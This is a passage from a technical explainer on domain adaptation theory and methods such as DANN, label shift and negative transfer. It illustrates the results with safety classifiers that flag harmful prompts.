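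However, putting the proxy into the bound is only a heuristic, because the proxy is a lower bound on the divergence and the theorem requires an upper one, as Ben-David and colleagues point out in their 2010 paper. First, a trained domain classifier is rarely the best possible one, and a better one would have a lower error and give a larger estimate of the divergence. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. Second, a domain classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ estimates the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which is no larger than the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence that the proof needs. A neural network with several layers can represent more of the sets on which two simpler classifiers disagree, but training it still gives no upper bound.

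Sample size is another obstacle. If a developer has $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the estimated bound, where $v$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ (a measure of how flexible the class is) and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The 2010 paper classified Amazon reviews with linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601, and had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each domain.

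Newer bounds have not solved this problem for neural networks. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 bounds and found that none of the papers that introduced them had calculated the whole bound on data. They then calculated four of the bounds for MNIST to MNIST-M and for a chest X-ray task, and every one was above 1. Some became informative after they trained the network briefly on part of the data and measured only how far its weights moved afterwards.

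### Does the bound at least rank features correctly?

Even when the bound is too loose to give a meaningful estimate of target error, it can help compare source domains. Blitzer and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of four product types and tested them on reviews of clothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated distance from clothing was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen goods. The more distant sources gave higher target errors, as the theory predicts.

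The 2006 paper by Ben-David and colleagues compared three sets of features for a classifier that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained the classifier on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. The three sets were the original features (about 3 million), 200 random combinations of these, and 200 features from structural correspondence learning, which relates words to each other through words that are frequent in both domains.

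| Features | Training loss on source | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the domains almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning did, but they more than doubled the target error because they also destroyed information about grammar. A low distance between domains helps little if the source error rises. Even structural correspondence learning reduced the target error by much less than the bound suggests. The proxy distance divided by two fell by 0.79, while the target error fell by 0.037.

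### What DANN lowers and what it cannot see

DANN's label loss lowers the first term of the bound, and its reversed domain loss lowers the second. The objective has no term for $\eta$, because measuring $\eta$ requires target labels. A developer with enough target labels to estimate $\eta$ well could train on them and would hardly need domain adaptation. Later bounds based on margins or $f$-divergences measure the difference between domains in other ways but still include a term like $\eta$.

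In their experiments on reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that $\eta$ was negligible because a classifier that gives positive words a positive weight and negative words a negative weight should work for any product. A safety team would need a similar argument that one rule separates harmful from harmless prompts in both domains.

Even if $\eta$ is small at the start, DANN may not keep it small. The 2006 theorem applies to features fixed in advance, while DANN changes the features during training. There are two ways to apply the bound to such a network:

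- If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every network that training could produce, the divergence and $\eta$ are fixed properties of the two domains. Alignment then changes neither of them, and the bound gives no reason to match features.
- If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the label classifiers that use the current features, alignment can lower the divergence. But $\eta$ now depends on the features as well, and it can rise.

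The second reading motivates DANN, but matching the features can increase $\eta$. If the feature extractor gives every input the same features, the divergence is 0. If half of the examples in each domain are also harmful, every label classifier has an error of 0.5 in each domain, so $\eta = 1$. DANN's label loss prevents this collapse because identical features would ruin accuracy on the source. It does not prevent the loss of information that matters only on the target. In some constructed cases, the source error and the divergence are both zero, but every target example is misclassified.

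There is some evidence that the joint error $\eta$ rises in practice. Researchers can estimate it on benchmarks, where target labels exist, by training a classifier on labelled features from both domains. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports an earlier finding that the joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on features from ResNet-50, an image network, before adaptation. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimated both the proxy distance and the joint error on photographs of objects, and also found that DANN had raised the joint error. Both papers promote rival methods, and this result helps their case, but it agrees with the theory.

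The same reasoning may explain why mSDA features improved accuracy on the target even though they made the domains easier to tell apart. The upper limit on target error can rise while the actual error falls, and the new features may also have lowered $\eta$, which the DANN papers did not measure.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can avoid the need for a small $\eta$ without some other assumption. The paper studied three conditions: a small divergence, a small $\eta$ and covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. When the first two hold, even ordinary training on the source works on the target. If only one of them holds, adding covariate shift is not enough for any algorithm, however much source data and unlabelled target data it has.

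Their main example uses points on a line. Suppose a guard reduces each prompt to one number and flags everything below a cutoff. The source consists of 1,000 equally likely harmless prompts, which get the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999. The target consists of 1,000 equally likely harmful prompts, which get the even numbers from 0 to 1,998. Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both domains, so none changes its label. Cutoffs can barely distinguish the domains, because any interval contains almost equal shares of both, and half the divergence is only 0.001. But a guard that flags nothing makes no errors on the source and misses every harmful prompt in the target. No cutoff works for both domains, and $\eta = 0.999$. The bound on target error is therefore $0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1$, which is exactly the error that occurs.

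The general theorem follows from a second version of the example, in which the target prompts are either all harmful or all harmless. The target prompts have no labels, so the developer's data are the same in both cases, however many prompts the developer collects. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces from these data, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

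A small $\eta$ is not enough by itself either. Suppose the source numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and prompts are harmful below 0.7, harmless from 0.7 to 0.9, and harmful again above 0.9. All target prompts are above 0.9. The best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which flags none of the target prompts. We could try to fix this by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Those are all harmful, so the reweighted guard flags every target prompt. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target prompts are harmful, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are harmless. In both cases $\eta$ is at most 0.2, and narrowing the two strips above 0.7 makes it as small as we like. Covariate shift can also hold in both cases if source and target numbers above 0.9 alternate as in the first example.

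These are worst cases, and real labels seldom flip between neighbouring inputs. Ben-David and colleagues had already noted in 2006 that such examples exist, but said they did not expect them in realistic tasks. The theorems show that a developer cannot infer success from unlabelled data alone, not that domain adaptation usually fails. A domain classifier with 50% accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a guard works on the target.

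### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The bound itself provides one guarantee, if the developer has reason to believe that $\eta$ is small for the features the network ends up with. Another comes from combining covariate shift with *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The target error is then a weighted average of errors on the source,

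$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\right].$$

If a type of prompt makes up 1% of the source and 10% of the target, each source mistake on it is given ten times the weight. Breitholtz and Johansson obtained their tightest usable bound with weights like these, on tasks chosen to satisfy both covariate shift and overlap. But no statistical test can verify covariate shift, and overlap is doubtful for a new type of attack. Overlap also helps little when the relevant source examples are extremely rare. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabelled target examples, so unlabelled data can provably help.

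A newer approach makes an assumption about one trained classifier instead of a whole class of classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that the disagreement rate rises from source to target by at least as much as the first classifier's error does. In an invented example, a guard has a source error of 0.04, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source prompts and 15% of target prompts. Under the assumption, the target error is at most $0.04 + (0.15 - 0.02) = 0.17$. With 10,000 examples from each domain, sampling error adds about 0.03 to this bound at 95% confidence.

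The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption, since Rosenfeld and Garg show that the two are equivalent apart from sampling error. They support the assumption with experiments on many image benchmarks, where the bound held almost every time, even when accuracy had fallen by as much as 70%. They did not test it on guard models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that a poorly trained critic can miss much of the possible disagreement, which makes the bound look tighter than it is and may make it wrong. The assumption also seems riskier for DANN than for ordinary networks, because adversarial alignment removes the differences between source and target features that a critic needs to find.

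## When does matching features make a classifier worse?

DANN can lower both the source error and the divergence between the domains while raising the target error. Researchers call this negative transfer, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2020) reviews about fifty approaches to overcoming it. It has at least four causes in methods that match features: source features from one class can be matched to target features from another, a class can be more common in one domain than in the other, the feature extractor can discard information needed to classify target examples, and the classes can end up closer together.

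### A definition and its baseline

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, give a formal definition. Let $A(S,T)$ be the classifier that an algorithm $A$ produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$. Negative transfer occurs if

$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big),$$

that is, if the same algorithm would have done better on the target without any source data. The definition has to refer to one particular algorithm. The best possible algorithm could always ignore the source data, so source data could never hurt it.

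Comparing an algorithm with the same algorithm trained without source data makes sense if some target examples have labels. In unsupervised domain adaptation none do, so the algorithm without source data can only guess. Wang and colleagues trained DANN to adapt from the Amazon photographs in the Office dataset to the SLR photographs. They first damaged the source data by giving each Amazon image a 90% chance of visual noise and a separate 90% chance of a random label. Without target labels, DANN reached 12.9% accuracy. Guessing among 31 classes gives 3.2%, so by this comparison there was no negative transfer. When 30% of the target training images had labels, DANN reached 51.3%, compared with 79.7% without the source data.

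A safety team that already has a labelled source needs to know whether alignment improves on ordinary training. If $h_\lambda$ is the network trained with alignment weight $\lambda$, negative transfer then means

$$R_T(h_\lambda) > R_T(h_0).$$

Most of the experiments below use this baseline, and so does the rest of this section.

Wang and colleagues also propose giving less weight to source examples that look implausible as target examples. They estimate each example's plausibility with a domain classifier that takes both the features and the label. With 30% of the target training images labelled, this reweighting raised DANN's average accuracy on the Amazon-to-SLR task from 68.8% to 83.4%. With no target labels, accuracy went from 37.8% to 37.9%. A team without target labels therefore has to look at the individual causes.

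### Matching the wrong classes

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, but every target example gets the wrong label. To apply this to a guard model, suppose each prompt is a single number $x$. Source prompts are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, and those above $-0.5$ are harmful. Target prompts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are harmful. A guard that flags everything between $-0.5$ and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\eta = 0$.

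One feature extractor adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. The last column of the table shows another, which also adds 1 to source numbers but replaces each target number $x$ with $2-x$.

| Prompt | $x$ | Feature (Zhao and colleagues) | Feature (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, harmless | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Source, harmful | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Target, harmful | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
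| Target, harmless | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under both extractors, the features of each domain are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can beat chance. Training on the source labels teaches the guard to flag features above 0.5. This rule classifies every target prompt correctly with the alternative extractor, but incorrectly with the extractor of Zhao and colleagues. With their extractor, any rule that is right about a feature value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its source and target error rates always add up to 1, and $\eta$ rises from 0 to 1.

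Ordinary training on the source would have done better than the bad extractor. A guard that learned to flag everything above $-0.5$ would flag all target prompts and get half of them right.

DANN's objective has the same value for both extractors, so it does not favour the good one. The network's architecture and starting weights determine which one training finds. Giving the domain classifier the guard's predictions as well as the features, as one successor of DANN does, would not make the objective favour the good extractor either. The guard computes its predictions from the features, so if the features match, the predictions match too.

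One way to rule out such cases is to assume that the target is connected to the source. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves a guarantee based on this assumption. Its simplest form assumes that the target consists of connected clusters, that all inputs in a cluster have the same label, and that each cluster overlaps with the source. In the paper's example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones.

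Suppose also that the feature extractor is continuous, that it leaves a gap between the features of the two source classes, and that target features occur only where source features do. Then a classifier with no source error has no target error. This is because a large dog can be changed gradually, without leaving its cluster, into a medium-sized dog that also occurs in the source. The features change continuously along the way, so they can't jump across the gap, and the large dog must be on the same side as the medium-sized one.

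The assumption fails in Zhao and colleagues' example because no target prompt lies near a source prompt. Text is not continuous, so the general version of the theorem requires a chain of examples with small steps between them. A reworded version of a known jailbreak might have such a chain, but an attack in a new encoding probably doesn't. Even if a chain exists, unlabelled data can't confirm that the label stays the same along it.

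### When attacks are more common in one domain

In the last example, half of the prompts in each domain were harmful. If that share differs between the domains, matching the features makes the classifier worse even when the feature extractor would otherwise have separated the classes.

Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of harmful prompts in the source and the target. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a guard flags the same share $q$ of each. The flagged share minus the harmful share equals false alarms minus misses, counted as shares of all prompts. The error rate is false alarms *plus* misses, so it is at least $|q-\pi|$ in each domain. Adding the two gives

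$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; |q-\pi_S| + |q-\pi_T| \;\ge\; |\pi_S-\pi_T|.$$

If 47% of the training prompts are attacks but only 1% of the traffic is, a guard whose features match exactly across the two has error rates on training prompts and traffic that add up to at least 46%. If it makes no errors on the training prompts, it flags 47% of traffic, and at least 46% of traffic is false alarms. Without matched features, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both domains has error rates of 5.2% on the training prompts and 1.1% on traffic. Wu and colleagues prove the bound for the special case where the error on the training prompts is zero.

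That ordinary guard flags about 43% of source prompts and 1.9% of target prompts. Guessing "source" for every flagged prompt and "target" for the rest would therefore be right about 70% of the time on equal numbers of both. Adversarial alignment would penalize the guard for this difference, even though it comes from correctly identifying harmful prompts. Under a large label shift, it is a sign of failure if a domain classifier can do no better than 50%.

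The bound assumes one threshold for both domains, but a team can choose a separate threshold for its traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat. The bound also doesn't limit the AUC. But a fully aligned extractor would still make almost half of the harmless traffic resemble attacks, and nothing in DANN's objective would make the real attacks score higher than that harmless traffic.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound that also covers features that match only partly. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

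$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad d_{\mathrm{JS}} = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Let $Y$ stand for the true labels, $\hat Y$ for the guard's predictions and $Z$ for the features. Then

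$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) &\le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,\hat Y_S) + d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T) + d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_T,Y_T) \\
&\le \sqrt{R_S} + d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T) + \sqrt{R_T}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle term can only grow in the second line, because computing predictions from features never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The outer terms are at most the square roots of the error rates. Since $(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b})^2 \le 2(a+b)$, it follows that

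$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ more than the features do. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the result to any number of classes.

For rates of 47% and 1%, with matching features, this bound gives only 0.13. When features match exactly, it is never more than half as large as the simple bound. Its advantage is that it uses the same divergence that DANN's domain loss approximates, so it describes what happens as training brings the features closer together. It also doesn't account for errors from wrongly matched classes. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it gives 0 for their own example, where the errors add up to 1.

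### How much damage label shift does in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested DANN on artificial data with two classes. The source was balanced, and 90% of the target belonged to one class. A classifier trained only on the source was 89.4% accurate on the target. DANN's accuracy was 59.1%, close to the 60% limit that the simple bound sets for a classifier with no source error. When the target was also balanced, DANN's accuracy was above 99%.

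They also used MNIST and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. To create label shift, they kept all ten digits in the source and only half of them in the target. The last column is one of their repairs, with the setting $\beta = 4$ explained below. The table shows accuracy on the target in percent:

| Source → target | Digits in target | Source only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
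| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| MNIST → USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS → MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

DANN improved accuracy considerably without label shift but reduced it in three of the four cases with label shift. In the exception, USPS to the MNIST digits 5–9, ordinary training gave such low accuracy that alignment still helped. The bound limits how well alignment can do, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will do better.

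Milder shifts in class proportions may also reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four pairs of standard digit datasets whose class proportions differ somewhat. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to label shift. The effect was larger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source, which supports their explanation, although wrongly matched classes could produce a similar pattern. Stopping training early would avoid the decline, but a developer can't see when it begins without target labels.

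### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues propose to require less than identical distributions. Target features may be more concentrated than source features, up to a limit, but may not occur where there are no source features:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1+\beta \quad \text{for every feature value } z.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives exact alignment, and a larger $\beta$ lets the target put more of its weight on one class. A perfect classifier may be possible only if $1+\beta$ is at least the larger of $\pi_T/\pi_S$ and $(1-\pi_T)/(1-\pi_S)$. In the artificial data, the larger ratio was $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.8$.

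In the version shown in the table, each training step uses the domain classifier to rank the source examples in the batch by how much they resemble the target. It then aligns the target with only the top $1/(1+\beta)$ of them, which is a fifth when $\beta = 4$. Wu and colleagues admit that sorting within small batches has no strict justification, but it worked well in their experiments. On the artificial data, all five of their relaxed methods reached at least 99.5% with $\beta = 4$.

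The results on digits vary more than the table shows. From MNIST to the USPS digits 5–9, the same method with $\beta = 1$ or 2 reached only about 49%, ten points below ordinary training. From USPS to all MNIST digits, every relaxed method did worse than DANN. Choosing well among these settings would require target labels, or at least a good idea of the label shift.

Another weakness appears when attacks are rare in the target. If attacks make up 47% of the source and 1% of the target, $1+\beta$ must be at least $0.99/0.53 = 1.868$ for the target's harmless prompts to fit into the harmless region. But once $1+\beta$ reaches $1/0.53 = 1.887$, the entire target fits there, so the guard could satisfy the constraint and miss every attack, with an error rate of only 1%. Slightly below 1.887, the constraint forces some traffic into the harmful region but doesn't determine which prompts go there.

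### Importance weights

Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep exact alignment but first correct the mix of classes. Each source example of class $y$ receives the weight

$$w_y = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)},$$

and the feature extractor matches the target with this reweighted source. In the running example, a harmful source prompt counts as $0.01/0.47$, or about 0.02, and a harmless one as $0.99/0.53$, or about 1.87. Both domains then appear to contain 1% attacks, and the simple bound drops to zero.

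The weights depend on the unknown share of attacks in the target. The method estimates this share from the guard's predictions. Let $C$ be the matrix of joint frequencies of predicted and true classes on the source, and $\mu$ the vector of predicted class frequencies on the target. Then

$$w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

For two classes, this calculation recovers the share of harmful prompts from the share a guard flags. Inverting $C$ is unstable with limited data, so in practice the algorithm solves a constrained least-squares problem. It updates the weights after each pass through the data.

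The estimate assumes generalized label shift, which means that within each class, the features have the same distribution in both domains, $p_S(z|y) = p_T(z|y)$, though the prompts may look different. If the assumption holds, the sum of the source and target error rates is at most twice the source error rate of the worst class. If it doesn't hold, the weights can be wrong. For example, if 1% of traffic is attacks, a guard with a recall of 90% in both domains and a false positive rate of 1% on the source but 3% on traffic would flag 3.9% of that traffic. The formula would then estimate the share of attacks at 3.2%.

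Wrong weights can also lead the algorithm to estimate the same wrong weights again. The algorithm of Tachet des Combes and colleagues starts with equal weights. Suppose that training then aligns the features completely while the source error is zero. If the guard flags 47% of traffic, the formula estimates that 47% of traffic is harmful, and the weights stay equal. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that any weights are stable in this situation and acknowledge that theirs need not converge to the true ones. The method therefore has to correct the weights before alignment goes too far. Even with correct weights, matching the reweighted features guarantees generalized label shift only if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, the same one in both domains, and wrongly matched classes violate this condition.

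Despite these gaps, the method worked well on images. On 100 tasks with different subsets of MNIST and USPS digits, it beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average. The true weights would have given 8.1. It also helped on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. After the researchers removed 70% of the source images in half of the classes, average accuracy was:

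| Method | Office-Home with label shift |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.3% |
| DANN | 51.8% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 57.6% |
| DANN with true weights | 60.9% |

Another test on digits supports the explanation. Reweighting only the domain loss, with the true weights, raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%.

Each of these accuracies is the best that a run reached on the target test data at any point in training, which a developer without target labels could not measure. The label shift was also mild. Removing images changed the relative frequency of two classes by a factor of about three, whereas the guard's ratio of harmful to harmless prompts changes by a factor of almost 90. The 30 or so harmful prompts in a batch of 64 source examples would together count for less than one example in the domain loss, so the alignment would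 learn very little about attacks. A team could at least avoid the circular estimate by measuring the share of attacks directly in a labelled random sample of traffic.

### Lost information and missing overlap

Even when attacks make up the same share of both domains, the feature extractor can match the domains by discarding information the classifier needs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two variables, each between $-1$ and 1. We can call the variables length and intent, and call a prompt harmful if its intent is above 0. In the source, harmful prompts are short and harmless ones are long, while in the target this is reversed.

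Half of the prompts in each domain are long, and half have a harmful intent, so each variable by itself has the same distribution in both domains. A feature extractor that keeps only one of the two variables achieves perfect alignment and zero source error with either one. The guard works on the target if the extractor keeps intent, but if it keeps length, the guard flags short prompts and is wrong about every target prompt.

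Discarding information cannot lower $\eta$, because the classifiers that use only the features are a subset of those the whole network could represent. DANN penalizes features that reveal the domain, and this can also remove features that distinguish attacks in the target domain.

Making the feature extractor invertible, so that the input can be reconstructed from its features, prevents information loss but doesn't make the source cover more of the target. A target input that had no counterpart in the source still has none. Any extractor that brings separate domains together must discard some of the information that distinguishes them.

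Johansson and colleagues also argue that alignment is often stricter than necessary, since overlap is enough under covariate shift. They compare two pairs of distributions. In the first, the source covers the whole target but in different proportions. In the second, part of the target has no source examples. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance measure, is smaller for the second pair, even though only the first allows reliable adaptation. Their own measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

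The measure depends on a cutoff $\epsilon$. Let $U$ be the set of feature values where the source density is below $\epsilon$ and the target density is at least as high as the source density. Under covariate shift, their bound for a classifier $h$ is

$$R_T(h) \le \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(z)\neq y\}\big] + \big[P_T(U)-P_S(U)\big] + I.$$

The first term is the source error, weighted by $w(z) = p_T(z)/p_S(z)$ where the source density is at least $\epsilon$, and by 1 elsewhere. The second measures how much of the target the source does not cover. The last term, $I$, is the extra error caused by target examples having different labels from source examples with the same features. It is zero if the feature extractor is invertible. Otherwise, a developer needs target labels to measure it.

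Johansson and colleagues draw two ideas for new algorithms from the bound, but don't report results for either. One is to penalize the features only where the source doesn't cover the target. The other is to add a loss for failing to reconstruct the input, so that the features keep more information. The case for reconstruction depends on their conjecture that $I$ grows as features become less invertible.

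Experiments with DANN suggest that lost information is the smaller problem, at least for digits. The source was all of MNIST, and the target was MNIST with some digits removed. Ordinary training should do well here, since the source covers everything in the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing but was no better than ordinary training when many were.

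A new label classifier, trained on DANN's frozen features with labelled target data, did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features still contained the information needed to recognize the digits, but the classifier trained on source data was using them wrongly.

This result is compatible with *Interventional Domain Adaptation*, which found that DANN raises the joint error. The joint error also rises when classes are matched wrongly, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where a classifier trained on target labels would still be perfect. Retraining on a small labelled target sample can therefore help a team identify the problem. If accuracy recovers, the features are intact but the classes were matched wrongly. If it doesn't, the extractor has probably lost information, though the sample may also be too small.

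### Features that match but separate the classes less well

Matching features can make information harder for a classifier to use, even when the features still contain it. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a 2019 analysis by Chen and colleagues, which found that adversarial alignment makes features more similar across domains but reduces the separation between classes.

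Their method begins with a matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of one batch. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions in the feature space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the features extend along it. According to the survey, only the directions with the largest singular values tend to carry knowledge that transfers between domains. The others may reflect differences between the domains, so adversarial training suppresses them too much. But *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* (2021), describing the same work, explains that separating the classes depends on all the directions, because a few can't express all the differences between classes.

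Suppose a guard's features have singular values of 10, 2 and 1, and the direction with the value 2 distinguishes questions about poisons from requests to make them. The first direction accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared values. If alignment shrinks the second value to 0.2, the guard can still recognize the topic but will be much worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Batch spectral penalization corrects this by adding a penalty on the largest singular values to the training objective. If it reduced the largest singular value of the original features from 10 to 4, the first direction's share of the sum of squares would fall from 95% to 76%, and the other two directions would matter more. *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* instead accepts that alignment loses some domain-specific information, mostly about the target, and trains additional features to restore it.

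Neither account gives a reason to expect the penalty to help with the other causes. Making the smaller directions more prominent doesn't change which target class is matched to which source class. It also doesn't affect the simple bound for label shift, which holds for any features that match exactly, however well they separate the classes on the source.

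## What did the successors of DANN change?

Relaxed alignment, importance weights and spectral penalties each address one cause of negative transfer. Most of DANN's other successors appeared between 2017 and 2022. They change how the networks train against each other, what the domain classifier receives, how it measures the difference between the domains, or which additional losses the network minimizes. Their inventors tested them mainly on images.

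### How the networks train

DANN uses one feature extractor for both domains, so the same parameters have to handle two kinds of input. Tzeng and colleagues gave each domain its own extractor in a method they call ADDA. Training happens in stages:

1. Train a source extractor $M_S$ and a label classifier on the labelled source data in the ordinary way.
2. Copy the source extractor to get a target extractor $M_T$, and freeze the original.
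3. Train a domain classifier $D$ to tell source features from target features, while the target extractor learns to produce features that $D$ takes for source features.
4. Classify target inputs with the target extractor and the label classifier from stage 1.

If $D$ outputs the probability that a feature vector comes from the source, the losses in stage 3 are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_D &= -\mathbb{E}_S[\ln D(M_S(x))] - \mathbb{E}_T[\ln(1-D(M_T(x)))], \\
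L_{M_T} &= -\mathbb{E}_T[\ln D(M_T(x))].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is the swapped-label loss, which keeps the gradient large when the domain classifier is confident and right. No label loss acts on the target extractor in this stage, so only its initialization connects each target class to the right source class. If the features of some target attacks start closer to those of harmless source examples than to those of source attacks, ADDA can align them with the harmless examples without any penalty.

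In 2017, ADDA reached 89.4% accuracy when adapting from MNIST to USPS, compared with 77.1% for gradient reversal. From USPS to MNIST, it reached 90.1%, compared with 73.0%. From SVHN to MNIST, the gain was only 2.1 points, and ADDA's result had an error margin of 1.8 points.

In a harder test, ADDA adapted a network from colour photographs of 19 kinds of household object to depth images, which record distance instead of colour. Accuracy rose from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a network trained on labelled depth images reached 46.8%. The network never recognized three of the kinds of object, before or after adaptation, and its accuracy on pillows and nightstands fell. A safety classifier that misses every example of some attack might also gain nothing from ADDA on that attack, since adaptation starts from its existing features.

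In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) kept DANN's losses and studied how the optimizer updates the parameters. They describe training as a game between the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. Gradient descent can move away from an equilibrium even if it starts nearby, unless the steps are very small.

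A game with two parameters shows why (the numbers are invented). Let $u$ belong to the feature extractor and $v$ to the domain classifier, with gradients $u + 10v$ and $v - 10u$. The equilibrium is at $u = v = 0$, and the terms with a factor of 10 come from the conflict between the two networks. With step size $\mu$, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

$$\sqrt{(1-\mu)^2 + (10\mu)^2}.$$

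At $\mu = 0.01$ this factor is 0.995, so training slowly approaches the equilibrium. At $\mu = 0.05$ it is 1.074, so the parameters spiral outwards. The conflict lowers the upper limit on the step size from 2 to about 0.02.

Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with Runge-Kutta methods, which engineers use to solve differential equations. The simplest version computes all the gradients $F(w)$ at the current parameters $w$, takes a trial step, computes the gradients again, and then moves from the original point by the average of the two:

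$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[F(w) + F\big(w - \mu F(w)\big)\Big].$$

In the invented game, this rule multiplies the distance by 0.953 at $\mu = 0.05$, so training converges at a step size where gradient descent fails. In practice, each step took less than twice as long.

On VisDA-2017, which tests adaptation from computer renderings of 12 kinds of object to real photographs, the new solver raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. The new runs also used a batch size of 128, so the solver may not account for the whole gain. For the digit experiments, Acuna and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on labelled target data. Better convergence also doesn't prevent classes from being wrongly matched. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the networks are at an equilibrium even though every target prediction is wrong.

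Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, blame instability on sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the label loss a lot. Their method, smooth domain adversarial training (SDAT), replaces the source label loss with its highest value within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\theta$ of the extractor and label classifier:

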